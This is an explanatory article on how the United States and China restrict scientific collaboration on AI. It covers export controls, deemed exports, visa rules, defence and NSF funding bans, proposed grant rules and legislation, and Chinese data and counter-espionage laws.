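# Restricting scientific collaboration on AI between rival countries

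## What does scientific collaboration on AI consist of, and which parts can a state restrict?

Governments restrict scientific collaboration on artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting how their scientists may work with those of a rival country. The main case is the United States and China, which from 2005 until about 2017 had the largest and fastest-growing scientific partnership of any two countries. By the end of that period, more than a fifth of American papers with a foreign co-author had a Chinese one, according to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*. The number of joint papers has since fallen. Both governments now limit such work, and AI is among the fields they guard most closely. These limits are part of decoupling, the deliberate reduction of scientific, economic or technical ties between two countries. The rules and practices meant to stop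 foreign states from misusing or improperly acquiring research are usually called research security.

Collaboration can rest on a formal tie or on individual contact. A formal tie between institutions or states, such as a treaty, a joint institute, a degree programme or a funded project, depends on a signed document. Individual contact needs no agreement between institutions, as when two scientists write a paper together or one sends the other a draft. Universities may sign a partnership under which hardly anyone works together, and professors may publish jointly for years without any agreement between their universities. A government can find and cancel a signed agreement far more easily than it can find and stop contact between individuals.

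### The layers of collaboration

The table lists the layers from most to least formal. Model weights, in the last row, are the numbers an AI system learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the system.

| Layer | Who must consent | Record it leaves | What a state can use against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between governments | Both governments | A signed text, usually public | Refusal to renew; a narrower text |
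| Agreement between institutions | The leadership of both | Contracts; reports of foreign funding | Disclosure duties; lists of barred partners; loss of grants |
| Funded project | The funder and the institutions | Applications, award terms, accounts | Money; penalties for breach of award terms |
| Student and staff exchange | The traveller, the host and the state that issues the visa | Visa files, enrolment and employment records | Visas; export licences |
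| Conferences and peer review | Organisers, editors, reviewers | Programmes and proceedings; most reviews stay confidential | Visas for attendance; sanctions on dealings with listed organisations |
| Co-authorship | The authors, sometimes an employer or funder | Names, affiliations and funders on the paper | Loss of later grants; investigation |
| Open release of papers, code and weights | Whoever holds the material | A public copy | Licences or secrecy rules before release; very little afterwards |

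The main agreement between the two governments is the U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement, which Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in January 1979. It covers the US government's own scientific work with China and has an estimated 30 agency protocols and 40 sub-agreements under it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). Because it is not a treaty that the Senate must ratify, the two executives can renew it, narrow it or let it lapse. They let it lapse in August 2024, then extended a narrower version for five years that December. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that the new version covers only basic research and explicitly excludes work to develop critical and emerging technologies. Those technologies include AI and quantum computing, according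 to the Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*. In a statement carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), a State Department official gave earthquake sensor data as an example of what the agreement still covers.

This changes little directly for a professor in Illinois who writes about machine learning with a colleague in Shanghai, since neither ever needed the agreement's permission. But they do lose political cover. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says in *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* that the agreement's language encouraged universities and laboratories to cooperate. The law blog China IPR (2025) objects that the renewed text covers only work between governments, although private participants are often more vulnerable when relations are bad. The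 two governments still talk about AI, and at a summit in September 2026 they agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents. But Donald Trump added that he did not want to open American AI up to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Joint institutes and funded projects are the best-documented form of collaboration and are easy to audit. The U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center, a ten-year project that the US Department of Energy and China's science ministry began in 2009, had more than 1,000 participants from American universities, national laboratories and industry. In 2017, American patent officials identified over 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the government agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service. American universities must also report significant foreign gifts and contracts to the Department of Education, and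 an institution that breaks the terms of a federal award may face a claim under the False Claims Act, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026).

A state can block academic exchange person by person by refusing visas. Exchange between the United States and China is very lopsided. In 2023 about 124,000 graduate students from China were in the United States, while a reported 469 American students were in China. From 2018 Chinese applicants faced long delays in visa renewals, and many could not be sure of finishing their degrees, according to Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). Short visits continue. *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), an article from the Chinese state outlet ECNS, reports that students from Yale and Renmin University took part in an AI-themed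 programme in Beijing in March 2026. It also mentions Track 2 dialogues on AI safety, which are talks between experts who do not speak officially for their governments.

States play little part in conferences and peer review. AI researchers publish many of their main results at conferences such as NeurIPS, which accepts about a fifth of the papers it receives, and the organisers rather than any ministry decide which papers to accept. Under American export law (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018), an author who submits work for publication may send it to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers, or to the organisers of an open conference, and the material already counts as published.

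Co-authorship needs even less permission, but it leaves a public record of who worked with whom and who paid. In February 2026 two committee chairmen in Congress wrote to NASA and the FBI about a professor at Stanford. They pointed out that the professor had acknowledged support from the Department of Energy on roughly 58 co-authored papers, and that 31 of these were with a Chinese research centre on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Mayer Brown cites the case as a sign of growing scrutiny. A count of co-authored papers does not show that anyone handed over controlled technology.

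Author lists also miss many collaborations. Laudel (2002), in *What do we measure by co-authorships?*, interviewed scientists and found that about half of their collaborations left no trace in formal publications, while about a third appeared only in the acknowledgements. Danús, Dinneen and colleagues (2026), in *Informal connections outweigh coauthorship ties in academic impact*, used the acknowledgements in journal articles to map informal ties. Scholars cut off from these ties had less impact, and the ties gave support that co-authorship did not capture. Neither study is about AI or rival states, but if Laudel's proportions hold there, a government that monitors only the author lists of joint papers would see perhaps a sixth of the collaborations.

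### Why AI is hard to fence off

AI researchers usually post a paper online as a preprint, before any journal or conference has reviewed it, and often post the code as well. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, examined AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and found an unprecedented surge after the release of ChatGPT, with universities still the largest source. Developers also post finished models online. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) tracks the spread of American and Chinese open models through mentions in preprints and the number of "forks", the copies of a code repository that other developers make to build on. A laboratory in a rival country can benefit from these papers, code and models without a partner if it has an internet connection and people who can understand the papers.

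A state can in principle control open release too. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), certain computer files that let a machine produce a firearm remain subject to export rules even after someone has posted them on the internet. A state may not be able to recover files once they are public, however, and the United States has mostly chosen not to control published research.

Much of the knowledge is also in researchers' heads. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at NeurIPS that year. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot releases its Kimi models openly as free downloads,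 and many American start-ups now build on Kimi and other Chinese models.

*Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, Hoover Institution, 2026) examines the 356 researchers credited on the seven main papers of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Eighty had at some time had an American affiliation, and most of those are now in China. This doesn't show how many American-trained researchers leave the United States, because a sample drawn from a Chinese company's papers will include many who returned. The more useful finding is that 145 of the 271 researchers with known affiliations had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, since American visa rules cannot restrict people who never apply for a visa.

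Dual-use technology has both civil and military applications. A program that identifies vehicles in aerial photographs may help a city plan its roads or help an army choose targets, and the underlying method may be the same. American policymakers worry especially about what they call military-civil fusion, China's strategy of putting civilian research to military use. Officials can often specify what makes a missile part military, but there may be no such specification for a general method of training neural networks, because its military character depends on how someone later uses it.

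### Subject, institution, person and money

For most purposes, restrictions can be classified by whether they apply to a subject, an institution, a person or a source of money. Ithaka S+R's *Understanding the Changing Terms of US–Sino Research Collaboration* describes American policies since 2018 that limit who may do research, which technologies may leave the country, which countries researchers may come from and which grants receive federal money.

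The exclusion of AI from the 1979 agreement restricts collaboration by subject. It applies regardless of who the Chinese partner is and does not affect research on other subjects, such as earthquakes. Export controls on a named technology work similarly, but their weakness in AI is that someone must define the technology.

Governments restrict dealings with particular institutions by naming them on a list. Dealing with a listed entity is then barred, penalised or allowed only under licence. The research topic may hardly matter, so a harmless project with a listed university can cause trouble while a sensitive project with an unlisted one does not. The restriction does not automatically continue to apply to a scientist who leaves a listed institution for a job elsewhere.

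Some restrictions apply to people, such as visa refusals. The US National Science Foundation also bars awards to people associated with "malign foreign talent recruitment programs", the American term for certain schemes foreign states use to recruit researchers.

Restrictions on funding leave the work itself legal. American law bars NASA from using federal funds to cooperate with China or Chinese companies, but scientists can still do such work with private funding. The US Defense Department's Section 1286 list combines two of these approaches. It names foreign institutions that the department considers a security concern in research, and researchers who work with them risk losing the department's funding.

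Suppose a computer scientist in Ohio wants to write a paper on image recognition with a colleague in Beijing. A rule restricting research by subject may not apply if they plan to publish everything. But the restrictions they face depend heavily on whether the colleague's university is on a restricted list, whether the colleague wants to come to Ohio for a term, and whose grant pays for the computers.

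### The fundamental research exclusion

Any freedom the pair in Ohio and Beijing have to work on image recognition dates back to the Cold War. In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring military technology through universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson of Cornell University concluded in 1982 that much technology had leaked, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. It also warned that the problem might grow.

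Ronald Reagan's White House took up that finding in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguishes this from proprietary work and from industrial development, design and production. The products of federally funded fundamental research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The directive was meant to keep research either secret or open, so where national security requires control, the agency must classify the work, and it should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant.

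That line was never entirely clear. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary from the time, found a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum through which the administration could still assert control. The directive's last sentence also allows restrictions provided for in other American statutes, and Congress can pass more such statutes.

Export law has its own version, the fundamental research exclusion. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations, which govern dual-use exports. Technology or software that arises from fundamental research falls outside these regulations if the researchers intend to publish it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*). A sponsor may still check a manuscript for its own confidential information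 or delay it briefly to protect a patent. If the researchers accept a wider restriction on publication, they lose the exclusion until that restriction ends. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its staff that the exclusion also requires them to have accepted no limits on team members' citizenship. So a group that agrees to keep Chinese nationals off a project to satisfy a sponsor may bring the whole project under the export rules.

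For example, a university group that finds a faster way to train a language model and intends to publish it can explain the method to a Chinese colleague without an export licence. The exclusion covers the results of research but generally not its inputs. If a chip company lends the group confidential, export-controlled design documents, those documents stay controlled even if the group publishes its results openly. Universities may set stricter limits. The University of South Florida tells staff in its *Resources for SRAs* that the exclusion does not cover collaboration with listed parties. The bureau's text of the exclusion contains no such limit, although sanctions and other rules may apply to the same partner. Since the start of 2026, the US government has also taken steps that may narrow the exclusion in practice.

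### Deemed exports

The chip company's documents would be a problem even if they never left the campus. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A conversation, a demonstration or a look at a screen can count as a release, as Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* explains to researchers. According to a trade-law briefing on JD Supra, the rule covers source code (the form of a program that people write and read) but not object code (the form that machines run).

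Suppose a doctoral student from China joins the group and opens the controlled design documents on a laboratory computer in Texas. Legally, the university has exported them to China, and it may have needed a licence first. The rule would not apply if the student held a green card. If the student was born in China but had become a Canadian citizen, the export would normally be to Canada, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* gives weight to the latest citizenship or permanent residence. The separate rules for military technology are stricter and count every country where the person has ever been a citizen or permanent resident.

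The deemed export rule applies only when both the subject and the person are restricted. Hiring a Chinese researcher is not in itself an export, and most university research involves no deemed exports, as Stony Brook points out. But to decide whether a student may open a file, a professor has to know how the export rules classify it, who supplied it and on what terms, and which citizenship the student acquired most recently.

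## Which US rules restrict AI research with rival countries?

US restrictions on AI research with rival countries come from several sets of rules rather than a single law. A professor in Ohio who wants to work with a colleague in Beijing has to consider export and visa rules, which apply no matter who funds the work, and the conditions that federal agencies attach to their research money. Those funding conditions have tightened fastest. The Defense Department now bars the use of its research money for work with institutions on its list, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of basic research at American universities, is following. The White House has proposed a far wider ban covering nearly all federal grants, but it was not final in early December 2026.

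The table gives the position at that date.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who must comply, and the risk | Exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Release of controlled technology to a foreign country or foreign national | Everyone; fines and prison | A licence; research meant for open publication | In force |
| Visa proclamation of 2020 | A Chinese graduate student's or researcher's ties to an institution that supports military-civil fusion | The traveller; refusal of a visa | Undergraduates, green-card holders, fields of no military use | In force |
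| US-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement | Joint work by the two governments | Government agencies; no penalty for private researchers | None needed for private work | In force, without AI |
| Section 1286 list | Defense Department money for fundamental research with a listed institution | Recipients of the department's money; loss of funding | Work on other money, on the wording of the department's notice | In force |
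| Wolf Amendment | NASA money for bilateral work with China | NASA and its grantees; loss of the award, a possible fraud claim | Authorisation by Congress; advance certification by NASA | In force since 2011 |
| NSF policy on restricted entities | NSF money for research with an institution on any of 12 lists, or with its employees | Grantees and their senior staff; loss of the award, a possible fraud claim | None announced | Announced in July 2026; NSF is phasing it in |
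| White House grant rule | Federal grant money for work with a "covered" foreign country or entity | Recipients of nearly all federal grants | A statute or an agency head's decision | Proposed; Congress has blocked it until 11 December |
| SAFE Research Act | A researcher's own or a collaborator's ties to a "hostile foreign entity" | Applicants for federal science grants; ineligibility | National security waiver | Dropped in December 2025 |
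| Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act | Federal research money for work with a listed entity or its associates | Everyone working on a federal award | Waivers on security or scientific grounds | In committee |

### Rules that apply whoever pays

Whether a scientist needs an export licence depends on the technology, the recipient's nationality and employer, and what the recipient will do with it, as Mayer Brown explains. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

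The fundamental research exclusion still protects scientists from export law, but they can no longer rely on it alone to judge whether a project is safe to take on. The change began in January 2021, when Trump issued a presidential memorandum on threats to the open research system in the last week of his first term. The Biden administration accepted its premise and told agencies to collect more information from universities and to require research security programmes. In January 2026 the Defense Department's research arm announced stronger security measures for fundamental research, which Reagan's 1985 directive was meant to keep open. A project can therefore be free of export controls and still be ineligible for defence money because of who takes part. The law firm Mayer Brown warned in March 2026 that the tightening could spread to the export rules.

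Congress has considered going further. A proposed amendment to the fiscal 2026 defence bill would have required universities to track researchers who left after doing Pentagon-funded work related to export-controlled dual-use items. The universities would have had to report any later work these researchers did with designated foreign entities to the Commerce Department. The amendment, which failed, would have covered researchers' knowledge and later careers as well as the files they handle.

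In May 2020 Trump issued Proclamation 10043, which suspends the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers who have studied at, worked for or taken money from an institution that supports China's military-civil fusion strategy. It exempts undergraduates, green-card holders and people in fields that would not contribute to that strategy, though AI is unlikely to qualify. The government did not publish its list of institutions, so applicants may not know beforehand whether an old degree will lead to a visa refusal. The proclamation has no expiry date.

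Policy on Chinese students has otherwise been inconsistent. In May 2025 the State Department promised to "aggressively" revoke their visas, including those of students in critical fields, but three months later Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. The United States has suspended almost all visas for Iranians since June 2025.

The renewed US-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement sets no penalty for a university scientist who works on AI with a Chinese partner. The new version leaves out AI and adds terms on researchers' safety and reciprocal access to data.

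Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires universities to report foreign gifts and contracts that total $250,000 or more from one source in a calendar year. According to National Law Review's *Section 117 Enforcement for Colleges and Universities*, this is still only a reporting duty and does not make any relationship with a foreign funder illegal. A university that fails to report may risk losing access to federal student aid. On 1 October 2026, the Association of American Universities sued over the Education Department's decision to publish donors' names after assuring universities that it would not. A court temporarily blocked the publication of names not yet released.

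### The Section 1286 list

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, Congress ordered the Defense Department to draw up this list. Early updates added dozens of service academies and defence laboratories, according to the risk-data company Kharon, and civilian Chinese universities followed in 2025. The current version, dated 23 July 2026, has 130 entries in China, Russia and Iran, with 88 of them in China according to reports in August 2026. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026), says it has confirmed that these institutions engage in activities that make the misappropriation of government-funded research more likely.

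For some years the list was mainly a warning. From fiscal 2026, the department may not spend money on fundamental research that involves collaboration with a listed institution, according to the notice reproduced in Soldier Systems' *DoW Updates Naughty List of 130 Foreign Academic and Research Institutions*. The department also advises "strict caution" about sharing data with those institutions.

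How much a university could lose is less clear. As the notice is worded, the ban applies to the research project: a professor could not use a defence grant to work with a listed university, but a colleague at the same university could do so with private money. Reuters' *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* describes the rule more broadly, as a bar on research funding for any entity that works with a listed Chinese university. If that were right, one professor's paper could endanger the whole university's defence grants. The notice is probably more accurate because it is closer to the legal source. But the department calls collaboration with listed schools "a compliance risk", and in August it announced it would investigate 30 American schools over such ties, so a cautious university may well act on the broader reading.

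The list may soon grow. In October 2026, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked the department to add 58 Chinese schools and 62 laboratories. If the department accepted every name as a new entry, the list would grow from 130 to 250. Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, reports that several of the institutions work on AI, semiconductors or quantum computing. They include Tsinghua University, which trained many of China's political and business leaders and whose business school has the chief executives of Nvidia, Apple and AMD on its advisory board.

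Timothy Heath, a former China analyst for RAND and the US military, told Kharon that the recent additions to the list reflect how deeply Chinese civilian universities now cooperate with the military. That is a reason to examine civilian universities, but the list names whole institutions rather than specific departments.

### NASA, the NIH and joint papers

Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment, a clause that Congress renews in its annual spending laws, has banned NASA from cooperating with China or Chinese companies unless Congress specifically authorises the project. NASA may also make an exception if, after consulting the FBI, it certifies to Congress beforehand that the work carries no risk of passing on technology or data that matter to American security or the economy. It must also certify that the work will not involve knowing contact with officials implicated in human rights violations.

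NASA's grant conditions extend the ban to universities. They treat Chinese universities as Chinese companies, and they apply even if no money changes hands. The ban covers only bilateral work, so a project among several countries may fall outside it.

The amendment does not mention joint papers, but the easiest evidence of a breach to find is a paper that lists a Chinese co-author and acknowledges NASA funding. House investigators claimed that the Stanford professor whom the two committee chairmen reported to NASA and the FBI in February 2026 had done NASA-funded research with a researcher at the University of Science and Technology of China. Mayer Brown calls this a potential violation, and it remains an allegation.

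The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most public medical research in the United States, requires prior approval for a "foreign component" of a grant. NIH grant policy has long said that this may include a collaboration with a scientist at a foreign site that is expected to lead to co-authorship. A group that trains a diagnostic model with a hospital in Shanghai may therefore need permission before it starts. The rule does not ban such work, and it also applies to partners in friendly countries.

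### The National Science Foundation's ban

The NSF used to weigh the risks and benefits of a Chinese partnership case by case, but on 8 July 2026 it announced that it would stop. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance* (2026) describes the ban set out in the NSF's letter to researchers, "Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities". NSF money may not pay for research in collaboration with a restricted entity or its employees. Senior staff on an NSF project may not work with such an entity on the research that the award funds. According to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*, they also may not hold a position at a restricted entity or receive research support from one for the duration of the award.

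The limits on positions and support also apply outside the funded project. A computer scientist with an NSF grant would have to give up a visiting post at Nanjing University, which is on one of the lists, even if the post had nothing to do with the grant. A privately funded paper with a colleague there still seems possible if the colleague's university contributes no support. But the NSF has not defined "collaboration". The University of Kentucky tells its staff that the agency appears to take a broad view of the term and has indicated that the policy may affect co-authorship.

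The policy relies on 12 lists, including the Section 1286 list and the Commerce Department's Entity List, that different agencies drew up under different laws. According to UCSF, the University of California's medical campus in San Francisco, the underlying restrictions vary from list to list. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, for example, is mainly meant to stop the department and its contractors from buying from those companies. In June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 entities to that list, including Alibaba and Baidu (Holland & Knight, 2026), both major AI developers that publish a good deal of research. Under the NSF policy, the list would also prevent a professor from using an NSF grant to write a paper with a Baidu employee.

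Because the lists are connected, one agency's decision binds another agency's grantees. If the Defense Department granted Moolenaar's request about Tsinghua, NSF-funded researchers would also be barred from working with Tsinghua on their awards, without a separate decision by the NSF.

*Science* reported that the ban covers "nearly all Chinese research institutions", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. That may be a little overstated. The lists include hundreds of leading universities, laboratories and other bodies, but in October Moolenaar was still asking for dozens of universities to be added to the Section 1286 list, so at least that list had large gaps. Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Won’t Fund Research Involving Chinese Scientists* (2026) refers more cautiously to many Chinese scientists and names Nanjing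 University, the Beijing Institute of Technology and the University of Science and Technology of China.

To enforce the ban, the NSF will require both the university and the senior researchers to certify compliance when they submit a proposal. The policy names no penalties, but agencies can usually reject a proposal or end an award. A false certification may also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which punishes false claims for government money. Steptoe points out that the act covers reckless statements as well as deliberate ones. A university therefore takes a risk if it certifies without checking its researchers' partners, and the lists it must check them against can change during a project.

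The NSF argues that the government has already judged these entities to be a danger to national security or foreign policy, and that its existing policies did not adequately address the risk. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* that Moolenaar called the ban "commendable and commonsense" and urged every agency to follow. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *Research at Risk* that the NSF now relies on lists instead of a careful procedure for evaluating each collaboration.

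The legal basis for the NSF's ban is also open to question. Reagan's directive allows restrictions on unclassified, federally funded fundamental research only where a statute provides for them. Congress ordered the Section 1286 list by statute, but the NSF announced its ban in a letter. The NSF could reply that it is only choosing what to fund, and that scientists can still do the research with other money. That reply is reasonable for a single paper, but less convincing for the rule on outside positions, which restricts what a researcher may do elsewhere.

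The start date is uncertain too. Inside Higher Ed gave it as 1 October 2026, but the letter mentions only an intention to begin during fiscal 2027, which runs from that date through September 2027. The University of South Alabama's *Research Security* page says the NSF has already begun to include the restrictions, before the policy takes full effect. It is also unclear whether the ban will apply to existing awards.

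### The White House's proposed grant rule

On 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, proposed rewriting the rules for federal grants in its *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). Most of the proposal is unrelated to foreign research, but a new section, 200.220, would bar recipients from spending grant money on any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" that involves a covered foreign country or a covered foreign entity. Covered countries include any "foreign adversary" and any "country of particular concern", according to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026).

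This is much wider than the NSF's ban because of how it defines an entity. According to the law firm Dorsey, the definition includes anything that a covered country owns or controls, and anything affiliated with its military, intelligence or security services. Most Chinese universities are public, so the clause, read literally, would cover nearly all of them, regardless of whether a university was on a list or what the research was about.

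Dorsey describes the section as an expansion of the Wolf Amendment to all federal awards. It would also cover multilateral projects, which the amendment does not. The ban would apply to research, technical assistance, travel and the university overheads charged to a grant. So a computer scientist might be unable to use a grant for a flight to a joint workshop in Beijing, or to take part in a project with British and Japanese groups that also included a Chinese state university. According to the American Physical Society's *Comment on Office of Management and Budget proposed rule* (2026), only a statute or the head of the agency could allow exceptions.

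OMB says the rewrite is meant to make agencies account for taxpayers' money and spend it on purposes Congress authorised. The executive summary gives many examples of spending OMB considers wasteful, including diversity programmes, gain-of-function research and fraud in Minnesota, but none involves joint research with a university in a rival country. Such cases may still exist. The American Physical Society replies that the rule would undermine peer review and international collaboration, which it regards as central to American leadership in science.

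The rule is not final. OMB took comments until 13 July and received at least 164,000, many of them critical. Grant recipients had been preparing for changes on 1 October. Congress then temporarily blocked the rule in a stopgap spending law, which passed the Senate by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). Trump signed it on 2 September. Section 157 forbids OMB to finalise the rule or a "substantially" similar one, according to BDO's *More Than a Funding Extension* (2026), and the block lasts until 11 December.

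Meanwhile, OMB continued its preparations. It consulted tribal governments, which also receive federal grants, on 9 and 10 November and promised to consider their views before taking final action, according to Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026).

The next spending law could change the position. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported on 3 December that OMB had asked Congress for what it would need in a funding extension to 31 March. If Congress renewed the block along with the funding, OMB could not finish the rule before April. If the block lapsed, OMB could finish it this winter. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Representative Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to lead the House Appropriations Committee, insists that any final spending agreement must stop the rule, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

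Individual agencies could also adopt the same terms. Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reports that more than 100 organisations complained to Congress on 5 November about agencies doing this, which they consider a way round the block. They said that the NSF and the Education Department had proposed rules that mirror OMB's, and that NASA, the Energy Department and others were trying to build parts of those rules into their own grant policies. It is unclear how many of these agencies have copied the section on foreign collaboration. Agency rules and a final OMB rule would probably both end up in court.

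### The SAFE Research Act and its successor

A new administration could reverse the NSF's ban with another letter. A statute would last longer, and Moolenaar has tried twice to get one passed. In August 2025 he offered the SAFE Research Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, 2025) would have changed who was eligible for federal science funding.

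The bill would have barred every agency that funds outside research from supporting researchers if they or a research collaborator were affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity". The ban covered affiliations at any time in the five years before the application, except those that ended within 90 days of the law's passage. The bill defined "affiliation" as "any affiliation, partnership, agreement, other research or teaching relationship" or similar transaction, including a visiting professorship. This definition is circular and sets no minimum, so even a two-week visiting professorship would have counted.

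The bill also defined collaborators broadly. A "covered research collaborator" included anyone in a rival country with whom the applicant had written a paper, done joint research, shared a grant or formally supervised a student or postdoctoral researcher in the past five years. The main ban used the looser phrase "research collaborator(s)", which the bill did not define but which presumably covered at least these people. So a professor in Ohio might have lost eligibility for an NSF grant on earthquake prediction because of an earlier paper on image recognition with someone at a listed university in Beijing, even if no federal money had funded that paper.

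The bill's definition of a hostile foreign entity covered organisations on 12 named lists. It also covered any other organisation in a rival country that was subject to that country's government's "jurisdiction or influence" and supported certain functions, including work on critical technologies and dual-use items, and scientific collaboration that materially contributed to such work. Every university in China is subject to the Chinese government's jurisdiction, and many of those with a serious AI department would probably have met the second condition too.

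For five years after an award ended, a researcher would have needed written permission from a senior official to share unpublished results or expertise from it with a hostile entity, and the university would have had to certify compliance every year. Applicants would have had to disclose travel to rival countries and participation in conferences run by organisations there. The Defense Department could not have funded any university that kept a partnership with a hostile entity, including a partnership that gave access to data or models. An agency head could have waived the funding bans in the interests of national security, but would have had to justify each waiver to Congress.

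Moolenaar's committee argued that joint institutes, talent programmes and university partnerships carried American-funded know-how to the Chinese military, and supported this with a series of investigative reports. University researchers and their associations objected that the act would punish open and lawful academic contact. The House included the act in its version of the defence bill, but the final version, which Trump signed in December 2025, left it out. The act's broad definitions and the universities' opposition may have persuaded negotiators to drop it, but the reason is unclear. The Defense Department's narrower ban on research with Section 1286 institutions took effect in the same fiscal year.

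A more limited bill, the Protecting American Research and Talent Act of September 2025, was already before Congress. According to Mayer Brown, it would deny universities federal funds for fundamental research with a covered entity. Covered entities would include the institutions on the Section 1286 list and any Chinese university that does research in support of national defence.

Moolenaar's second attempt, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), also restricts funding. Introduced on 19 May, it would bar anyone working on a federal research award from using the award's funds to collaborate on research with a listed entity or "an individual associated with such an entity". Senator Banks had introduced a nearly identical bill, the U.S. Senate's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), five days earlier.

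The new bill drops the five-year look-back, the limits on what researchers may share after an award, and the open-ended category of unlisted hostile entities. The professor in Ohio would no longer lose a grant over an old paper with a colleague in Beijing. But the bill settles the question that the NSF left open by expressly defining collaboration to include co-authorship, the exchange of data or software, and joint supervision of students, as long as they form part of the funded project. It does not define "associated", so it is unclear whether a former employee or a part-time lecturer of a listed university would count. The White House's science office would have to issue guidance on such points.

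The waivers are also broader than in 2025. An agency head could allow a collaboration that is essential for a clearly defined scientific or public health purpose and could not reasonably succeed without the foreign partner. But the bill covers at least 14 kinds of list, plus any other list that the president or certain cabinet members designate for restrictions on dealings with foreign entities. The executive branch could therefore extend the ban without returning to Congress.

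The House bill went to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology and the Senate bill to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Both will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends in early January 2027. Moolenaar tried to add the SAFE Research Act to the annual defence bill, which was still unfinished at the start of December.

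## How do China and other governments restrict the same work?

China restricts joint AI research mainly by controlling which data, technology and people leave the country. American funding rules depend mostly on who the foreign partner is, and China has no published list of foreign universities comparable to the Section 1286 list. So a professor in Beijing who wants to write a paper with a colleague in Ohio has more reason to check what she may send there and whether she may travel than to look up the colleague's university.

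Some of these controls are published law and others are still drafts. The only evidence for the travel limits on leading AI researchers is press reports that rely on anonymous sources.

### Data and espionage

The Data Security Law of 2021 gives special protection to "important data" and a higher level of protection to "core data". China's cyberspace regulator broadly defines important data as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Anyone sending such data abroad must first pass the regulator's security assessment. In March 2024 the regulator eased the rules for academic cooperation by exempting data that contain no important data or personal information. The Beijing professor could therefore send photographs of machine parts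 to Ohio fairly easily, but hospital scans or pictures of faces would be harder to send.

Government-funded scientists must also give their research data to their own institution before they give it to a foreign journal, under measures that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2018. They can still publish, but the institution can first check what is going abroad.

The legislature also broadened the Counter-Espionage Law, with effect from July 2023. The law had centred on state secrets and intelligence, but it now also covers other documents, data, materials and items that bear on national security and interests. It does not define those interests, so a scholar with an unclassified, unpublished dataset from traffic cameras cannot tell from the text whether she may safely share it. It is unclear how often the authorities have used the wider definition against researchers.

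### Technology exports

China has two systems for controlling technology exports. One covers dual-use and military items under the Export Control Law, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国出口管制法* (2020). The law applies to technical data as well as goods, and it restricts both transferring controlled items out of China and, for Chinese citizens and organisations, supplying them to foreign individuals or organisations. A professor in Beijing who shows controlled data to a visiting American may therefore be exporting it, much as an American university may under the deemed export rule.

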